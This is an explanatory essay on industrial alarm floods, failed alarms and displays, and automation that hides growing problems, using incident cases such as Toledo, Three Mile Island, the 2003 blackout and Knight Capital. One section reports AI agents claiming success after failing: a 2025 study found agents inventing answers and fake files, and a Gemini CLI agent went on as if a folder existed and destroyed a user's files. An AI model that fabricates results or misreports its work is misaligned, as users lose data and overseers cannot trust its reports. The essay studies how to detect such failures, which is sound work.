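Engineers usually configure alarms one at a time, setting a limit for each measurement and having the system sound an alarm when the measurement crosses it. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, trace many alarm problems to this "one measurement - one indication" approach. Each alarm may be sensible on its own, but the measurements in a plant depend on each other. If a cooling pump stops, the flow and pressure in its pipe fall, the vessels it cooled get hotter, their pressure rises, and safety devices may stop other machines, which have their own alarms. A single fault can therefore produce dozens of accurate alarms.

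Alarm limits also tend to suit normal operation, so when a unit shuts down, the low-flow alarms sound even though the operator expects low flow. A measurement that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm again and again.

Alarms have also become easier to add. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) notes that until the 1970s each alarm took up panel space and engineering time, so somebody had to justify it. In a modern control system, an engineer can add one with a click.

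Panels also gave every lamp a fixed place, so operators could recognize a fault by the pattern of lights. Most modern systems instead show a scrolling list, which gives the order of the alarms but not where in the plant they come from, and new alarms push earlier ones off the screen. The order can also mislead, because the alarm nearest the cause may come late in the list. For example, a pressure sensor may reach its limit within seconds, while a level sensor close to the original fault takes minutes.

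*Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes a more recent alarm flood. On 20 September 2022, a series of upsets that had begun that morning at the Ohio refinery ended with naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowing into a drum meant for fuel gas. The release and fire killed two employees. In the 12 hours up to the fire, 3,712 alarms sounded at a console that normally has one operator.

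At 6:10 p.m., an alarm colour-coded as high priority indicated a high level in the drum, but no operator radioed the staff outside until 6:17. By then the console had received 55 alarms. The fire started at 6:46. The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow into the drum from the unit the naphtha was coming through, and it might have led the operators to the source. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve feeding naphtha to that unit stayed open until 7:04.

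During those 75 minutes, the console received 765 alarms from 203 different sources. Six sources accounted for nearly half, and one sounded 22 times in a minute. Even if each source had sounded only once, the operators would still have received 27 alarms every ten minutes. Besides reducing repeats, the refinery needed a way to deal with many different alarms that had a common cause.

### What the standards count as manageable

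The best-known figures come from EEMUA 191, a guide the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. The US standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 use similar figures. The table combines EEMUA figures reported by CSB and by *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an article in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*.

| Situation | Alarms per operator in ten minutes | EEMUA's assessment |
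|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | under 1 | the goal |
| Normal operation | 2 | manageable |
| Normal operation | 5 | probably too demanding |
| After an upset | under 10 | manageable |
| After an upset | 20 to 100 | hard to cope with |
| After an upset | over 100 | excessive, and the operator will very likely stop using the system |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than one person can deal with them. In practice, industry defines this as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Under IChemE guidance, the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, which prevents one long flood from being counted as several short ones.

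ISA-18.2 recommends that a system spend less than about 1 percent of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. CSB objects that 1 percent of a month is 7.2 hours, and if those hours all fall in one shift, the operator may be overwhelmed even though the plant has met its target. The limit on the average rate, about 12 alarms an hour, has the same weakness. A console could receive 3,712 alarms in one 12-hour shift, as Toledo's did, and still meet the limit if it received five an hour for the rest of a 30-day month, because it would average about ten an hour. On the day before the fire, the Toledo console had averaged 9.46 alarms an hour.

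CSB therefore asked the standard's publisher to add targets for single alarm floods, including their length and peak rate. The Toledo refinery now analyses floods daily as well as monthly, and CSB reports that the refinery also tracks each console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

The standards agree, but they aren't independent evidence. Tank Storage's *New Edition of EEMUA 191 Released* describes both ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 as aligned with EEMUA 191. EEMUA 191 grew out of a survey of control rooms that Bransby and Jenkinson carried out for HSE in the 1990s. Chemical Engineering, another trade magazine, says the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees.

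Figures like these can come to seem authoritative merely by being repeated. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) traces one of them through successive editions of EEMUA's guide. Bransby and Jenkinson had proposed a score for how useful operators find their alarms, and admitted that its weights were "fairly arbitrary". The guide's first edition left out that admission and suggested a target score of 2.0, with a warning that the number came from experience, not theory. By the third edition, EEMUA had also dropped the warning but kept the target.

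### What happens at higher rates

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, had Louisiana State University test how many alarms people can handle on a pipeline simulator. Students responded as quickly to ten alarms in ten minutes as to one, but significantly more slowly to 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) describes the drop in performance between ten and 20 alarms as severe. The students responded faster when the display grouped alarms by category instead of listing them by time.

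The researchers then tested refinery operators and pipeline controllers for an hour at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. The professionals spent about 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, because they needed longer to assess new ones. At 30 alarms, a queue began to form. They saved time for the high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less on the low-priority ones. When they repeated the students' task, they were about as fast as the students at ten alarms in ten minutes and about twice as fast at 20, so the benefit of experience may not show when there are few alarms.

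The queue at the highest rate is what arithmetic would predict. If λ is the number of alarms per second and s the seconds each one takes, alarms occupy a share ρ of the operator's time:

ρ = λs

If 30 alarms arrive every ten minutes and each takes 26 seconds to handle, the operator has 780 seconds of work every 600 seconds. The operator can handle 23 of them, so the backlog grows by about seven alarms every ten minutes.

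Delays become long well before that point, because alarms come in clusters. If they arrive at random, handling times vary widely (in the standard model, exponentially) and the operator takes alarms in order of arrival, the average wait before the operator starts on an alarm is

W = sρ / (1 − ρ)

With s at 20 seconds, this gives:

| Alarms in ten minutes | Share of time occupied | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
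| 10 | 33% | 10 s |
| 20 | 67% | 40 s |
| 25 | 83% | 100 s |
| 28 | 93% | 280 s |
| 30 | 100% | grows without limit |

These are long-run averages, and a short flood may end before the waits get that long. But an operator who receives 25 alarms in ten minutes has very little slack, because three more would nearly triple the average wait.

Chemical Processing calls the ISA and EEMUA numbers conservative based on this evidence, which seems right for someone who only answers alarms. But the article also notes that operators do other work, and that a target means little unless it states how much other work it assumes. During the Toledo flood, the operators were also adjusting most of the equipment by hand. If talking on the radio and moving valves take half of an operator's time, the limit of 30 alarms falls to 15.

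People can read alarms much faster than they can deal with them. Stanton and colleagues had 45 people sort messages from a real power plant into four target alarms and everything else, while also judging whether pairs of rotated figures matched. A message arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2, 6 or 10 percent were targets. Participants detected targets less well at one message a second than at the slower rates, with no difference between the slower two. The share of irrelevant messages made no significant difference, but each group had only five people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In a more realistic simulation, Hollywell and Marshall concluded that control-room operators were comfortable with 15 messages a minute if they had no other tasks.

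That is 150 in ten minutes, or 15 times the threshold for a flood. The two findings are compatible because sorting a message takes a few seconds, while finding and fixing the problem takes much longer. Halving the messages will therefore help operators who must investigate each one far more than operators who only need to glance at them.

### Reducing the flood

Most plants start by reviewing their alarms one by one, a process called rationalisation. HSE's guidance says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out before the condition gets worse, so the reviewers have to decide what the operator should do and how long that takes. If the only response is to inform somebody else, ISA-18.2 suggests sending the message to another system. Such a review could remove many alarms. In a fertilizer plant that Kragt and Bonten studied in 1983, only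 7 percent of alarms led to any action.

An alarm that calls for no action may still help an operator follow what the process is doing, so removing it can hide useful information. Operators also tend to disagree about which alarms are useful. Atkinson had qualified operators rate the same alarms in the same simulated emergencies, on a five-point scale from requiring action to being a nuisance. Their agreement was 0.175 in one exercise and 0.196 in the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Thirteen operators rated one alarm and, between them, gave it all five ratings. A review that relies on a single experienced operator may therefore remove alarms that colleagues depend on.

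The reviewers then rank the remaining alarms by how serious the consequences are and how soon they will follow. Emerson, which sells control systems, gives typical targets of about 5 percent high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low. The top level has to stay small because high-priority alarms wait longer when there are more of them. In the queueing model, at 28 alarms in ten minutes, an operator who ignores priority will start on a high-priority alarm after 280 seconds. An operator who always takes high-priority alarms next will start on them after about 20 seconds if they make up 5 percent of the total, and after about 74 seconds if they make up 80 percent.

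In the model, the operator can pick out the urgent alarms instantly. Picking them out also takes time, as the seven-minute delay at Toledo shows. Ranking can also hide a serious fault whose early signs are all minor, because the operator leaves the low-priority alarms for later.

Repeated alarms are easier to remove. With a deadband, a high-level alarm that sounds at 80 percent might not reset until the level falls to 75, so small movements around the limit produce one alarm instead of twenty. A delay, like the one recommended for hospital monitors, keeps the system silent unless the condition lasts. CSB concluded that these two techniques would have made the Toledo flood more manageable and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second is less certain because there were so many different alarms. A deadband also gives no second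 warning if the level drops to 78 percent and rises again, and a delay hides short surges.

Software can reduce the number of different alarms by replacing a group of related alarms with one, or by suppressing those that follow from a known event. If a compressor stops, for example, the system reports the stoppage and withholds the low-flow alarms it would cause downstream. But if a pipe has also broken, it may cause the same low flow, and the software will withhold those alarms too. The Toledo refinery's revised policy therefore allows suppression only where it cannot lead to a hazardous situation, which requires engineers to anticipate which failures could occur together.

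Experiments support alarm suppression less than its popularity suggests. Stanton and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita of a display that cut alarms by 80 percent and colour-coded the rest. Operators who used it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control than operators with a conventional display. A 1985 study at Norway's Halden Reactor Project also failed to show that a logical alarm reduction system improved performance. Stanton and colleagues suggest that operators had to search for information the missing alarms would have given them. Both studies are old, and the 1989 display changed the colours as well as the number of alarms, so that study can't isolate the effect of suppression. Still, the studies suggest that in control rooms, as in hospitals, fewer alarms don't necessarily lead to better responses.

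Operators can also suppress an alarm themselves by shelving it, which silences it for a limited time, usually because they already know about it. At Toledo the maximum was 12 hours, and some alarms could not be shelved. As a tower upstream of the fuel gas drum filled with naphtha, an operator shelved both of the tower's high-level alarms, so they disappeared from the active list while the tower was on its way to overflowing. Shelving made sense as a way to cope with the flood of alarms, but it removed a reminder of a worsening problem. A plant can limit that risk by showing shelved alarms on a separate list and bringing them back if the condition changes.

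Standing alarms stay active for a long time, perhaps because a sensor is broken or a machine is out of service. They clutter the display, and because they are already active, they can't sound again if the problem gets worse. Emerson's typical target is fewer than five alarms that have lasted more than 24 hours. Repairing a broken sensor clears the alarm without hiding anything, whereas raising the limit until the alarm stops makes an abnormal condition look normal. If staff turn an alarm off while a machine is idle, a person or an automatic system has to turn it back on when the machine restarts.

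An overview display gives the operator another way to find the cause without changing the alarms. It shows the main flows, levels and temperatures together, arranged by their place in the plant, so that the operator can see at a glance that a vessel is filling. It has room for only a few measurements, so it may not show a fault elsewhere. It also depends on its sensors as much as the alarms do.

All of these measures still rely on the operator to save the plant, which HSE's last recommendation was meant to avoid. Atkinson notes that safety studies often assume, without any real justification, that an operator will fail to respond properly to one alarm in ten. When many gas alarms went off at once on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, an operator with 18 months' experience had to evaluate them and sound the general alarm, but never did, and 11 people died. Automatic protection can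 handle some such cases. In others, the best response to a flood of alarms may be to slow or stop the process. CSB concluded that shutting down the Toledo unit, or circulating its contents without processing more oil, would probably have let staff cope with the alarms. It recommended giving employees clear authority to stop unsafe work. Slowing or stopping reduces production, so operators need to know beforehand that managers expect them to do it.

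### Alert queues in computer security

Analysts in a security operations centre investigate alerts from software that monitors an organization's computers and networks for attacks. They face the same problem as refinery operators, but at a slower pace. Refinery alarms come in bursts when something breaks, while security alerts arrive all day and wait in a queue. An analyst can leave an alert until the next day without seeing any immediate harm, even if an attacker is copying files in the meantime.

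The software examines so many events that its false alarm rate largely determines how many analysts are needed. If it screens a million events a day with the deletion monitor's false alarm rate of 1 percent, it will produce about 10,000 false alerts. At ten minutes each, those would keep more than 200 analysts busy for an eight-hour shift. If the software flags only one harmless event in 10,000, two analysts can almost keep up with the 100 or so false alerts.

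Some industrial remedies have direct equivalents in security software. It can group the alerts from one attack into a single case, as a control system groups the alarms from one stopped compressor, and rank cases by the importance of the machine involved. Analysts can also mute an alert that a harmless program keeps setting off. But unlike an equipment fault, an attacker may study the alert system, then imitate the harmless program or set off hundreds of minor alerts to hide the one that matters.

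AI systems can now investigate alerts and close those that look harmless. This makes the queue shorter, but it reduces the number of missed attacks only under certain conditions. Suppose analysts have time to read a share c of all alerts, choose them at random, and recognize every attack they read about. They miss a share 1 − c of the attacks that produced an alert. If an AI system closes enough alerts for the analysts to read all the rest, they miss only the attacks that the system wrongly closed, a share m. The system therefore helps if

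m < 1 − c

A team that could read only 40 percent of its alerts, chosen at random, would miss 60 percent of attacks even if it judged every alert it read correctly. It would benefit greatly from a system that wrongly closes the alerts for 20 percent of attacks. The same system would harm a team that had been reading every alert. Real analysts don't choose at random and do make mistakes, so the point at which the system starts to help will differ, but the benefit still depends on how many alerts were going unread.

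Staff can't tell whether a particular system helps from the number of alerts it closes or the hours it saves, because nobody knows how many attacks it has wrongly dismissed. They can estimate how many by re-examining closed alerts, but they need to check a lot of them. If they examine a random 300 and find no attacks, they can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1 percent of closed alerts were real attacks. A system that has closed 9,500 alerts could still have missed up to about 95 attacks.

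## What happens when a display is wrong or an alarm stays silent?

A silent alarm can mean that all is well or that the alarm has stopped working. Supervisors usually assume that all is well, which is understandable, since an alarm is meant to let people attend to something else until it sounds. But relying on it is safe only while it works. A wrong display can be just as harmful, because it gives the supervisor no reason to look further.

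How much a silence reveals depends on how often the alarm normally sounds. Let p be the probability, before the silence, that the alarm has stopped working. If a working alarm sounds at random, on average λ times an hour, it will stay silent for t hours with probability e^(−λt). By Bayes' rule,

P(stopped | silence) = p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−λt))

Suppose the initial probability that an alarm system has failed is one in 1,000. On a console that averages nine alarms an hour, a single silent hour raises that probability to 89 percent. If an alarm normally sounds once a month, an hour of silence barely changes the probability, and even a silent month raises it only to about 0.3 percent. Supervisors therefore can't tell from silence alone that an alarm for a rare danger has failed. On a busy console they could, but they would have to notice the silence.

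### The valve lamp at Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. All of this was normal. The valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes.

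A control-room lamp showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. The plant had installed the lamp after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but the lamp could not detect a recurrence because it showed only the commanded state, which is what the control system has signalled the equipment to do. The measured state is what a sensor detects the equipment doing. The two differ only when the equipment fails to carry out a command, which is when an operator needs to know. The error was reversed at Milford Haven, where the control system showed a shut valve as open.

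Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators soon cut this to less than 100. They were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, and their training had taught them not to let it fill up. The level was rising, but before long the cause was steam from water boiling in the reactor, which pushed liquid into the tank. The gauge was accurate, but the operators used the level in that one tank to judge whether the whole system had enough water.

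They also had evidence that the valve was open. The pipe below it reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a slight leak had kept the pipe close to 200°F in normal operation, so the shift supervisor attributed the higher reading to leftover heat. At 4:11, an alarm indicated high water in the reactor building's sump, another sign of a leak. More than 100 alarms had sounded by then, and the printer that recorded them eventually fell more than two hours behind.

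In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a drain line the operators had opened. At 6:22 they closed a backup valve. One of them later testified that they could think of nothing else to try. By then the top of the core was out of the water and the fuel was overheating.

A position sensor on the valve, or a flow sensor in the pipe below it, would have shown that the lamp was wrong. Investigators concluded that the accident would have remained minor if the operators had realized the valve was open and had closed the backup valve. At the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open while the reactor was at 9 percent power, and operators shut it off after about 20 minutes without serious consequences. But a better indicator would not have corrected the operators' training, and the accident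 would also have stayed minor if they had left the emergency pumps running.

### The alarm software that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy, an electric utility in Ohio, lost three major transmission lines to overgrown trees within 36 minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official 2004 report, *August 14th Blackout*, shows that FirstEnergy's operators had no working alarms during this time and didn't know it. Other lines became overloaded, and the resulting blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

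| Time | Events on the grid and in the computers | What reached the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls after its last valid alarm | No notice of the failure |
| 14:27 | A line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm, but a neighbouring utility calls about it at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and the stalled program moves to a backup | No notice, though IT staff get an automatic page |
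| 14:54 | The backup fails | No notice, though IT staff get another page |
| 15:05 | The first of the three lines goes out of service | No alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it | Still no alarms |
| 15:32 | The second line goes out | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The third line goes out | No alarm |
| 15:42 | IT staff first learn that the alarms have stopped | An operator has noticed that nothing seems to be updating |

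The rest of the system was mostly still collecting correct data. If the operators had known the alarms were out, they could have searched their screens for changes, though slowly. They took the lack of alarms as evidence that their own lines were fine and discounted the calls they received. When the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called again at 15:19 to confirm the 14:27 event, a FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no trouble or alarms.

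Some signs of the failure were visible in the control room. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts of power flows kept scrolling, but the pens drew a straight line at the last valid value. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed or reported the flat charts. A frozen reading looks the same as a steady one unless the display also shows when it was last updated.

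NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the organization that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organizations. That is fair, because FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, yet the utility still had nothing to alert operators when the software failed. FirstEnergy was also responsible for the trees. But working alarms would have given the operators a chance to act. The Task Force's modelling indicates that cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept a fourth major line in service, though perhaps not the third.

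### Heartbeats and stale data

A heartbeat is a signal that a working detector sends at regular intervals. A separate monitor, often called a watchdog, raises an alert if the signal stops, so supervisors don't have to notice the silence themselves.

The grid standard *TOP-010-1* now requires transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies control-room staff when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples. The monitor may be part of the same control system, but it must keep working when the alarm processor stalls.

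A heartbeat must also come from the function it is meant to monitor. When FirstEnergy's IT staff restarted the server, its diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, but the alarm program was still frozen. A heartbeat that checked only whether the program was running would have given the same false reassurance. A better test would feed an artificial event into the system every minute and check that the corresponding alarm reaches the operators' console.

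The watchdog's threshold trades speed against false alerts. If one test message in 1,000 is lost by chance, a watchdog that reacts to every missing message will raise a false alert about 1.4 times a day, and operators may learn to ignore it. If it waits for three missing messages in a row, chance losses will cause a false alert less than once in a thousand years, though network faults can block several messages at once. With the three-message rule, FirstEnergy's operators would have learned of the failure by about 14:18, 47 minutes before the first of the three lines went out.

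Displays need a similar safeguard, and NERC suggests marking readings as suspect when they fall outside a set range, have not updated within a set time, or were typed in to replace a sensor's value. A colour change is enough to mark them. The time limit has to suit the measurement, since a minute-old reading is suspect if it normally refreshes every two seconds, but not if someone enters it every hour.

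### A second, independent measurement

A heartbeat can't reveal every fault, because a sensor may send regular updates and still be wrong. Only another measurement can then expose the error. The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005 shows how independent that measurement has to be.

A tank's level gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in, so the control-room display showed a constant level. The high-level alarms used the same gauge, so they stayed silent. A separate switch was supposed to detect overfilling, but it was in the wrong position and didn't work. The tank overflowed, and the petrol formed a large cloud of vapour, which exploded. The fire spread to 20 tanks.

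The tank appeared to have a gauge, several alarms and a backup switch, but its protection that night depended entirely on the gauge. Suppose, for illustration, that a gauge and a switch each fail in a share q of fillings, and that a fraction β of those failures have a common cause and disable both. Then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If the gauge and the alarm each fail once in 100 fillings and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 fillings. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause (β = 0.1), such as a maintenance contractor who misunderstands both devices, both fail together about once in 925. An alarm adds no protection against gauge failures if it uses the gauge's own signal, which makes every gauge failure a shared one (β = 1), or if its switch is disabled.

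The gauge had stuck repeatedly before, and staff had resorted to timing the filling of tanks with alarm clocks. This gave them a crude measurement that didn't depend on the gauge, because the flow rate multiplied by the time gives the amount of fuel added. Software could make the same comparison continuously and raise an alert whenever fuel is flowing in but the level isn't rising, which would detect the stuck gauge well before the tank was full.

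People also need a rule for when two measurements disagree. In 2003, American Electric Power's equipment correctly recorded the line event at 14:27, and a technician at the substation verified it. But FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed, so FirstEnergy insisted that nothing had happened at its end, and at 15:20 American Electric Power decided to treat part of its own evidence as a "fluke". A safer rule would be to treat the disagreement as an alert and have someone check the line's condition directly.

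### Knight Capital's unread emails

An accurate and timely warning is useless if nobody is responsible for reading it. Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, received such a warning on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In the preceding days, Knight had installed new software on the servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, so some of the new orders would switch it on there. A change in 2005 had also left Power Peg unable to recognize when it had filled an order,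 so it would keep sending more orders.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight Capital sent 97 emails to a group of employees. The emails mentioned the order router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Power Peg was an obsolete function, so even someone who read that it was disabled might have been reassured.

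After the market opened, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an automatic alert. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, and the account combined trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Knight then removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

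The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by including the emails in its system monitoring or having a second person check the installation. The emails would have been useful only if Knight had assigned them to someone who knew what they meant and had the authority to keep the router disconnected. With 89 minutes available, the system could have notified someone else if that person didn't acknowledge the first message within a few minutes.

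Once trading started, Knight lost money so quickly that an automatic stop would have been much safer than another alert. Knight had no adequate control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have halted the router when it kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. Knight also had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading.

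An alert about a broken monitor should go to the people who depend on the monitor as well as those who repair it. When FirstEnergy's servers failed, automatic pages went to IT staff, who responded but did not tell the operators about the failure or ask them to confirm that the alarms were working again.

### AI agents that report success after a failure

An AI agent's report that it has finished a task resembles silence from an alarm, because it suggests that the supervisor needn't do anything. If the agent succeeds in a share s of tasks and always reports those successes, but also reports success in a share c of its failures, then

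P(failed | reported success) = (1 − s)c / (s + (1 − s)c)

If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and reports half of its failures as successes, about one in 19 of its success reports will be false. If it reports all of its failures as successes, one in ten will be false, and the reports will not help anyone decide which work to check.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested what agents do when they can't complete a task as instructed. In some tests, an agent had to download a file and answer a question that depended on its contents, but the download was impossible. Most agents usually didn't mention the problem, and many made up a plausible answer. In a significant proportion of cases, the agent created a fake file and saved it on the user's computer. The user would then see an answer, and perhaps a file, as if the download had worked. Because the tests were designed to make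 agents fail, they show how 2025 agents handled failure but not how often users encountered false reports in ordinary work.

A case from July 2025 resembles the valve lamp more closely. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, records that Anuraag Gupta was using Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to reorganize files. The agent issued a command to create a folder and carried on as if the folder existed, though it didn't. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. According to the database's account of Gupta's analysis, each file therefore got the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.

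Gupta discovered the problem when the new folder was missing, and asked the agent to undo the moves. After several failed searches, the agent wrote, in a message quoted by Slashdot, that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently". This account comes from Gupta, who also published what appears to be a record of the session. The agent's explanation is a guess made after the files were gone.

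Mitchell and colleagues propose checking agents' summaries against the raw logs of their actions, which could expose an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. But in Gupta's case, a log that recorded only commands would have included the one to create the folder, and a supervisor might have concluded that the folder existed. The log would also need to record the result of each command or, better, the state of the disk afterwards.

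*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that grades an agent's work again when the agent claims success on a test task but the recorded score shows a failure, because the original grader may have been wrong. The system classes the claim as a lie if the second grading proves that the agent failed, and leaves it unconfirmed if the grading can't be repeated. "Lie" here means only that the claim was false, since the check can't establish whether the agent knew it was.

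Much everyday work has no grader to rerun, but software can often check the result directly. For Gupta's files, it could have checked before the first move that the folder existed, which would have prevented the loss. Comparing the number of files before and after the second move would have limited the loss to one file.

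## How can an automated system warn that it is near its limits?

An automated system can report how hard it is working, how much capacity it has left and how fast that reserve is shrinking. Many systems report none of this. They compensate for a growing problem with hardly any outward sign, and the supervisor learns of it when the system can no longer compensate.

### Corrections that hide the problem

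Suppose a disturbance D pushes an aircraft to one side, and the autopilot can push back with a force of up to U. The push left over is all that moves the aircraft:

remaining push = 0 while D ≤ U, and D − U after that

While D grows from zero to U, the pilots see the aircraft flying straight. If the autopilot then disconnects, its correction disappears and the pilots must counter all of D at once. Bainbridge had warned of the same effect in process plants.

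In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989; final version published 1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that the poor feedback automation gave its supervisors was to blame for accidents, rather than too much automation, as people thought.

One of Norman's cases is a fuel leak on a three-engine airliner at 35,000 feet. The second officer noticed that fuel was disappearing from a tank that wasn't feeding any engine, and mentioned it. The captain sent the second officer to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll because it was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been turning the wheel to keep the wings level, and any of the three crew members could have seen that it was turned. Norman later took part in an informal re-creation in a simulator, where the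 second officer again failed to notice the wheel despite having read the incident report.

Norman then imagines a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. If the first officer had to correct more and more, he or she would probably mention it, and the captain would start looking for the cause. Autopilots give no such warning. Norman's explanation is that the automation works without this feedback, so a designer can leave it out and still finish a working device.

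People can also lose track of a problem without automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer made most of the required callouts and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered anyway. In a United Airlines simulator study where captains feigned subtle incapacitation, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman takes these cases as evidence that the underlying problem is missing feedback rather than automation. They also weaken the comparison between automation and a first officer, since human colleagues don't always speak up either.

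David Woods, who studies how people and machines fail together, and Nadine Sarter described cockpit automation of the 1980s as "strong, silent, difficult to direct". Woods borrowed the medical term decompensation for a two-stage pattern in which a system holds a problem in check and then collapses. The symptoms reveal little during the first stage, so Woods advises watching how hard the controller is working relative to what it can do.

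### What two autopilots were correcting

Norman's first example was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost thrust in its outer right engine over the Pacific in February 1985. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how the captain left the autopilot on for 3 minutes and 40 seconds while the aircraft slowed down. The attitude display showed level wings or a very slight left bank, and the heading drifted by only about 4 degrees, but the autopilot had turned the control wheel 22.9 degrees to the left to counter the uneven thrust. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the aircraft rolled right and fell from 41,000 feet to 9,500. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

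In Norman's summary, the crew didn't know about the problem until the autopilot reached its limit. According to the NTSB, however, the flight engineer saw the engine fail to respond and told the captain, who later disconnected the autopilot deliberately. The crew knew about the engine but not how much the autopilot was correcting for it. The NTSB's account supports Norman's argument better than his own summary does, because another alert about the engine would have given the crew no new information.

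On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer 120, was approaching Detroit through cloud and snow. A thin, rough layer of ice had formed on its wings, possibly too thin for the pilots to notice. They had accepted an instruction to slow to 150 knots but had not extended the flaps, which would have given the plane more lift. The autopilot was flying an intended left turn when the plane began to go out of control. The table is based on the NTSB timeline.

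| Time | Aircraft and autopilot | What the pilots could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| 15:54:10 | The bank reaches about 23° left at 156 knots. The autopilot then turns the wheel right, but the bank keeps steepening | A slight wheel movement against the turn |
| 15:54:16 | Engine power starts to rise, and soon the right engine is producing more than the left | Whirring like that of the trim motor |
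| 15:54:21 | The bank is still steepening | The captain mentions the low-speed indicator |
| 15:54:24 | The bank passes 45° at 146 knots, and the autopilot disconnects | Chimes, a spoken "autopilot" warning and, at about the same time, the shaking control column that warns of a stall |
| 15:54:26 | The bank reaches about 140° and the nose is 17° down | The control column stops shaking |
| 15:54:29 | The nose is almost 50° down | The first spoken "bank angle" warning |

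All 29 people on board died. In the two seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the control wheel swung from 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left because nothing was holding it against the roll.

The NTSB considered the earlier cues on Comair 3272 too subtle and brief to prompt the aggressive action the pilots needed. Until about eight seconds before the upset, the control wheel had moved no more than 10 degrees and the bank had not passed 30 degrees, only slightly more than the autopilot would normally command. The NTSB recommended a spoken or audible warning whenever an aircraft exceeds the greatest bank or pitch its autopilot can command. On this flight, that warning would have sounded about eight seconds before the autopilot disconnected. The existing warning, set to sound at a bank of 50 degrees, came five seconds after the disconnection.

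Eight seconds is short, but simulator tests indicated that the pilots could have kept control by reducing the wing's angle to the oncoming air at any time until the autopilot disconnected. The NTSB concluded only that the pilots "might have been able to avoid" the upset with an earlier warning. It mainly blamed the Federal Aviation Administration's standards for flight in ice.

It also recommended that pilots of such aircraft fly by hand whenever they turn on the anti-ice equipment, which would let them feel the wheel getting heavier. In a later incident, pilots on Westair flight 7233 felt their Embraer 120 shudder in ice, disconnected the autopilot themselves and recovered after dropping 600 feet below their assigned altitude. The two flights differed in other ways, including the use of de-icing equipment, so the comparison can't prove that hand flying made the difference. Flying by hand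 also takes up attention during an approach, when pilots are already busy. Norman's remedy would keep the autopilot and make its effort noticeable.

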